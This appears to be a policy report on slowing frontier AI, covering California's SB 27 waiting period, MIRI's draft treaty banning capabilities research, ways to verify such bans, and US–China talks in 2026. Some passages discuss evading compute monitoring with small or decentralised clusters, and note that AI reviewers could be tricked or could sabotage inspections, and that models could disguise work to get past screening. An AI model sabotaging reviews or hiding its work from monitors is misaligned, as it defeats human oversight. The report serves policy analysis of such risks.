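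Amodei wants Congress to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. His proposals for a federal law have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). However, OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

California may require a waiting period by law. On 8 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would take effect on 1 April 2027. The bill combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of a company's compute that may go to frontier research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.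 During the wait, a developer could train and test the new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate its own frontier research.

The bill's supporters include Lifland and his colleagues, who advised one of its sponsors. The waiting period would start when the developer last changed the model's weights, so a company that kept adjusting a model would have to keep waiting. This closes one loophole in a rule that counts from the end of training, a date the company can largely choose. Customers could use the model during the wait, so the bill would do little to delay products for the public. However, unless the bill also covered models bought from others, two developers could each use the other's newest model for research while waiting to use their own.

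## A draft treaty that bans AI capabilities research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban much AI capabilities research worldwide, whereas a waiting period only limits which AI models may take part in it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, so they want to prevent it until someone does, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, although they concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

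### Why the draft limits both chips and research

The draft sets limits on the compute anyone may use to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

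The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. To enforce the limits, member countries would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

These limits would not work for long if training methods kept improving. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began would need 10^22 FLOP a little over four years later. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent, in a week and without permission. At tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for the present pace, this would take two years.

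Progress can also come in jumps, which would leave governments little time to lower the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that a completely different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start. A ban on research alone would fail too, because developers could still train models with more compute.

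### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would make models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities or for evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

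Under the draft treaty, a new international technical body would sort AI capabilities research into "controlled" and "prohibited" work. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would make the decisions. Scientists could do controlled work, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited work, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft does not specify which projects belong in which category.

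The division could later change what counts as restricted and which restricted work is prohibited. If a delay would endanger security, the head of the technical body could make either change immediately, for 30 days. After that, the change would lapse unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and each could veto any change. The emergency power suits a fast-moving field, but it could make a legal project illegal overnight.

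The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models. It also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the research does not advance general abilities.

### Three sample projects

An optimizer is the part of the training software that adjusts a model's weights after each error. If a team found a new one that halved the compute needed to train a language model, Article VIII would almost certainly cover it, even if the team had tested it only on a small model.

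An optimizer that made training 10% more efficient would be a harder case. The improvement is not dramatic by itself, but twelve like it would make training about three times as efficient, which is a typical year's progress. According to the draft's commentary, the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The division would have to choose between letting ordinary progress continue and banning much everyday engineering.

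Under the draft treaty, a hospital team could train a network to find tumours on scans without approval if the run used less than 10^22 FLOP. For larger runs, the technical body could make exceptions for medical technology. The ban on capabilities research would affect the team only if it invented a design that also improved general-purpose models. The draft requires each country to provide a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries. The transformer could have been one of these, since it was originally a translation tool.

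**A decentralised training method** splits one training run among computers in different places. It may save no compute, but the draft restricts it because it could defeat the monitoring of chips. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to require monitoring, could together perform 10^24 operations in about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. Frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing better decentralised methods, according to *The Closing Window*.

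### How inspectors could check for banned research

A data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, but a research idea leaves few traces. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, looked for ways to detect banned research and lists 28 of them in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, sting operations |
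| Known organisations that might break the rules | 12 | Review of research code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what people ask AI models to do |
| The spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting existing methods, preventing the development of models that can do AI research |

He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret programme, an established company that generally obeys the law, and an academic or small group that may act out of conviction. Governments already know where to find the companies, so they could send inspectors. For the other two kinds, they may first have to discover that a project exists.

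The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The draft treaty estimates that there are about 5,000 at the leading companies, starting from the roughly 2,700 contributors that six developers had named in their publications. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

Scher expects that making the research a crime would deter most researchers and investors. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level. This is his own speculation, with no data behind it. The growth equation, with λ at 0.6, gives an idea of what such a fall would achieve:

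| Research effort remaining | Improvement in methods per year | Time for a 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3-fold | 4 years |
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 17 years |
| 1% | 1.07-fold | 66 years |

If λ were 0.3, a fall to 10% would only halve the growth rate, and the 100-fold improvement would take about eight years. The table also assumes that the remaining effort stays constant, but a single state programme that kept growing, or used AI to do its research, could shorten these times considerably.

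#### Rewards, inspectors and code review

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests modeling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It gives people who report wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state laboratory is far riskier than reporting financial wrongdoing, so the draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Cash rewards might be harder to agree on, because governments could see them as payment for betraying one's country.

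Inspectors could work on site at known companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at an AI company would have a harder job because they would have to judge whether an ordinary-looking software change was a forbidden discovery.

AI could help by reading the company's code and experiment records and reporting only likely violations, which would also protect trade secrets. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws in code. But inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code, that nobody could trick the AI, and that the AI would not sabotage the review.

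Inspectors could also check large training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A group that had secretly found a better method would then get caught if it used the method on the biggest clusters, but it could still use it on chips that inspectors had not found.

#### Why small clusters escape detection

About half of the methods in Barnett's catalogue needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Under the draft treaty, their owners would not have to declare them, because the limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s. Inspectors who found one would still have to prove that someone had used it for banned research.

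Researchers are more likely to be detected when they need to confirm that a method works in a large model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale, a group with eight chips might find a promising idea but not be able to tell how good it is.

#### How automated research cuts both ways

AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the systems can run on consumer hardware. A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI can replace the experts, chips will be enough, and governments will no longer be able to find a project by watching the few people able to run it.

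People object less to close monitoring of an AI system than of a person. Inspectors could screen everything that a model on a monitored chip reads and writes, while few countries would accept such screening of scientists. Scher warns that users or models could disguise their work to get past the screening. It would also have to cover nearly all relevant chips, because a model can run on so few of them.

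The draft treaty places few restrictions on the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research much. By October 2026, METR was tentatively attributing most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict how people use some existing models, making it more intrusive than MIRI's draft.

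### How restraint gets harder with time

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He considers a country's refusal of inspections reversible, because the country could later accept them. Continued algorithmic progress is one of five developments he rates as almost impossible to reverse, since a treaty can't make people forget a better method once it has spread.

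A dangerous model would be similarly hard to get rid of. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few would be enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during training. Even a government that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

Barnett expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would require at least some limits on research. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so he wants governments to prepare before they decide whether to slow AI at all. They could track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor data centres and talk to rival states. These steps would be much less burdensome than a ban and would be useful for many other policies.

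Scher and Barnett co-wrote the draft treaty, so their later papers are not independent support for it. But they are fairly open about its weaknesses, and Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research.

### Surveillance and freedom of inquiry

The treaty would let governments interview researchers, track where they work and place foreign auditors in their organisations. Scher also lists software that monitors employees' computers, secured workplaces without personal devices, and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

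Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They think narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. People who expect superintelligence soon will find this argument persuasive, but those who think it is a century away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

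The ban would also restrict teaching and publishing. American courts rarely let the government stop speech in advance, so these restrictions would probably face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the limits to be as narrow as possible. They cite the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons and the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as precedents. Neither is a close match, because the born-secret rule covers a subject that few people outside government laboratories work on, and the biologists at Asilomar chose their own limits.

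### Lost benefits

The treaty would preserve much of the value that AI has today by allowing existing models and specialised research, but it would give up whatever more capable general models could have added. The draft has no end date, but it suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problem of making AI behave as intended, and once governments can control misuse.

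Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that societies impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could accept this reasoning and still reject the treaty.

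The treaty's drafters also considered a shorter pause, during which AI systems would do the safety research. They think this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

### Secret programmes and countries that do not sign

A state could sign the treaty and continue the research in secret. If the Executive Council ordered an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council could only order inspections unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to request short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no member has ever requested one.

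The draft relies heavily on each country's own satellites and spies to detect violations. A large secret programme would need many chips and some of the few people able to do frontier research, and other governments might notice if those people suddenly stopped working in public. Barnett mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A small team looking for a completely new kind of AI would be much harder to find than a missile, because it might need only ordinary computers.

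Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would let members disrupt a dangerous project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Members would agree not to retaliate, but countries that hadn't signed would not be bound by that agreement. The treaty could therefore lead to a war over a project whose purpose members had misjudged.

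Leaving the treaty would be difficult too. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Without them it could not quickly start building advanced AI. The draft does not explain how anyone would make a nuclear power comply.

### The argument from competition with China

Many American officials oppose slowing down because they fear China would take the lead. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

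Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a global treaty, though they admit that the United States would lose its lead. They argue that the lead is not worth keeping if it ends in a superintelligence that nobody can control, which would threaten the winner as much as everyone else. China's leaders would also have to believe this.

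A lead can also make restraint easier. Calero thinks the United States could slow its own research if it were far enough ahead. In May 2026, Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, staying ahead gives the United States bargaining power, but to get an agreement, it would eventually have to offer limits on its own companies.

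A country's efforts to stay ahead in AI can make an agreement harder to verify. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips again in November, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own. A second chip supply chain would give inspectors more factories to watch.

### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The US and China began to discuss AI risks in 2026, but the topics they announced did not include limits on research. At their summit in Beijing in May, they discussed keeping terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that affect national security. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).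 China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue was part of their trade negotiations.

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington that week and reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Trump said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, but hours later Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human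 oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

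These steps resemble the start of a gradual route that Scher and colleagues describe as one way to reach their treaty. That route begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and measures to build trust. They also recommend hotlines between the governments. Dario Amodei suggested a similar order to the UN Security Council in September, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and adding ways to verify commitments later. A warning channel requires each government to disclose an accident it already knows about, while Article VIII would require them to let a rival examine their research and to stop work that both consider vital to their security.
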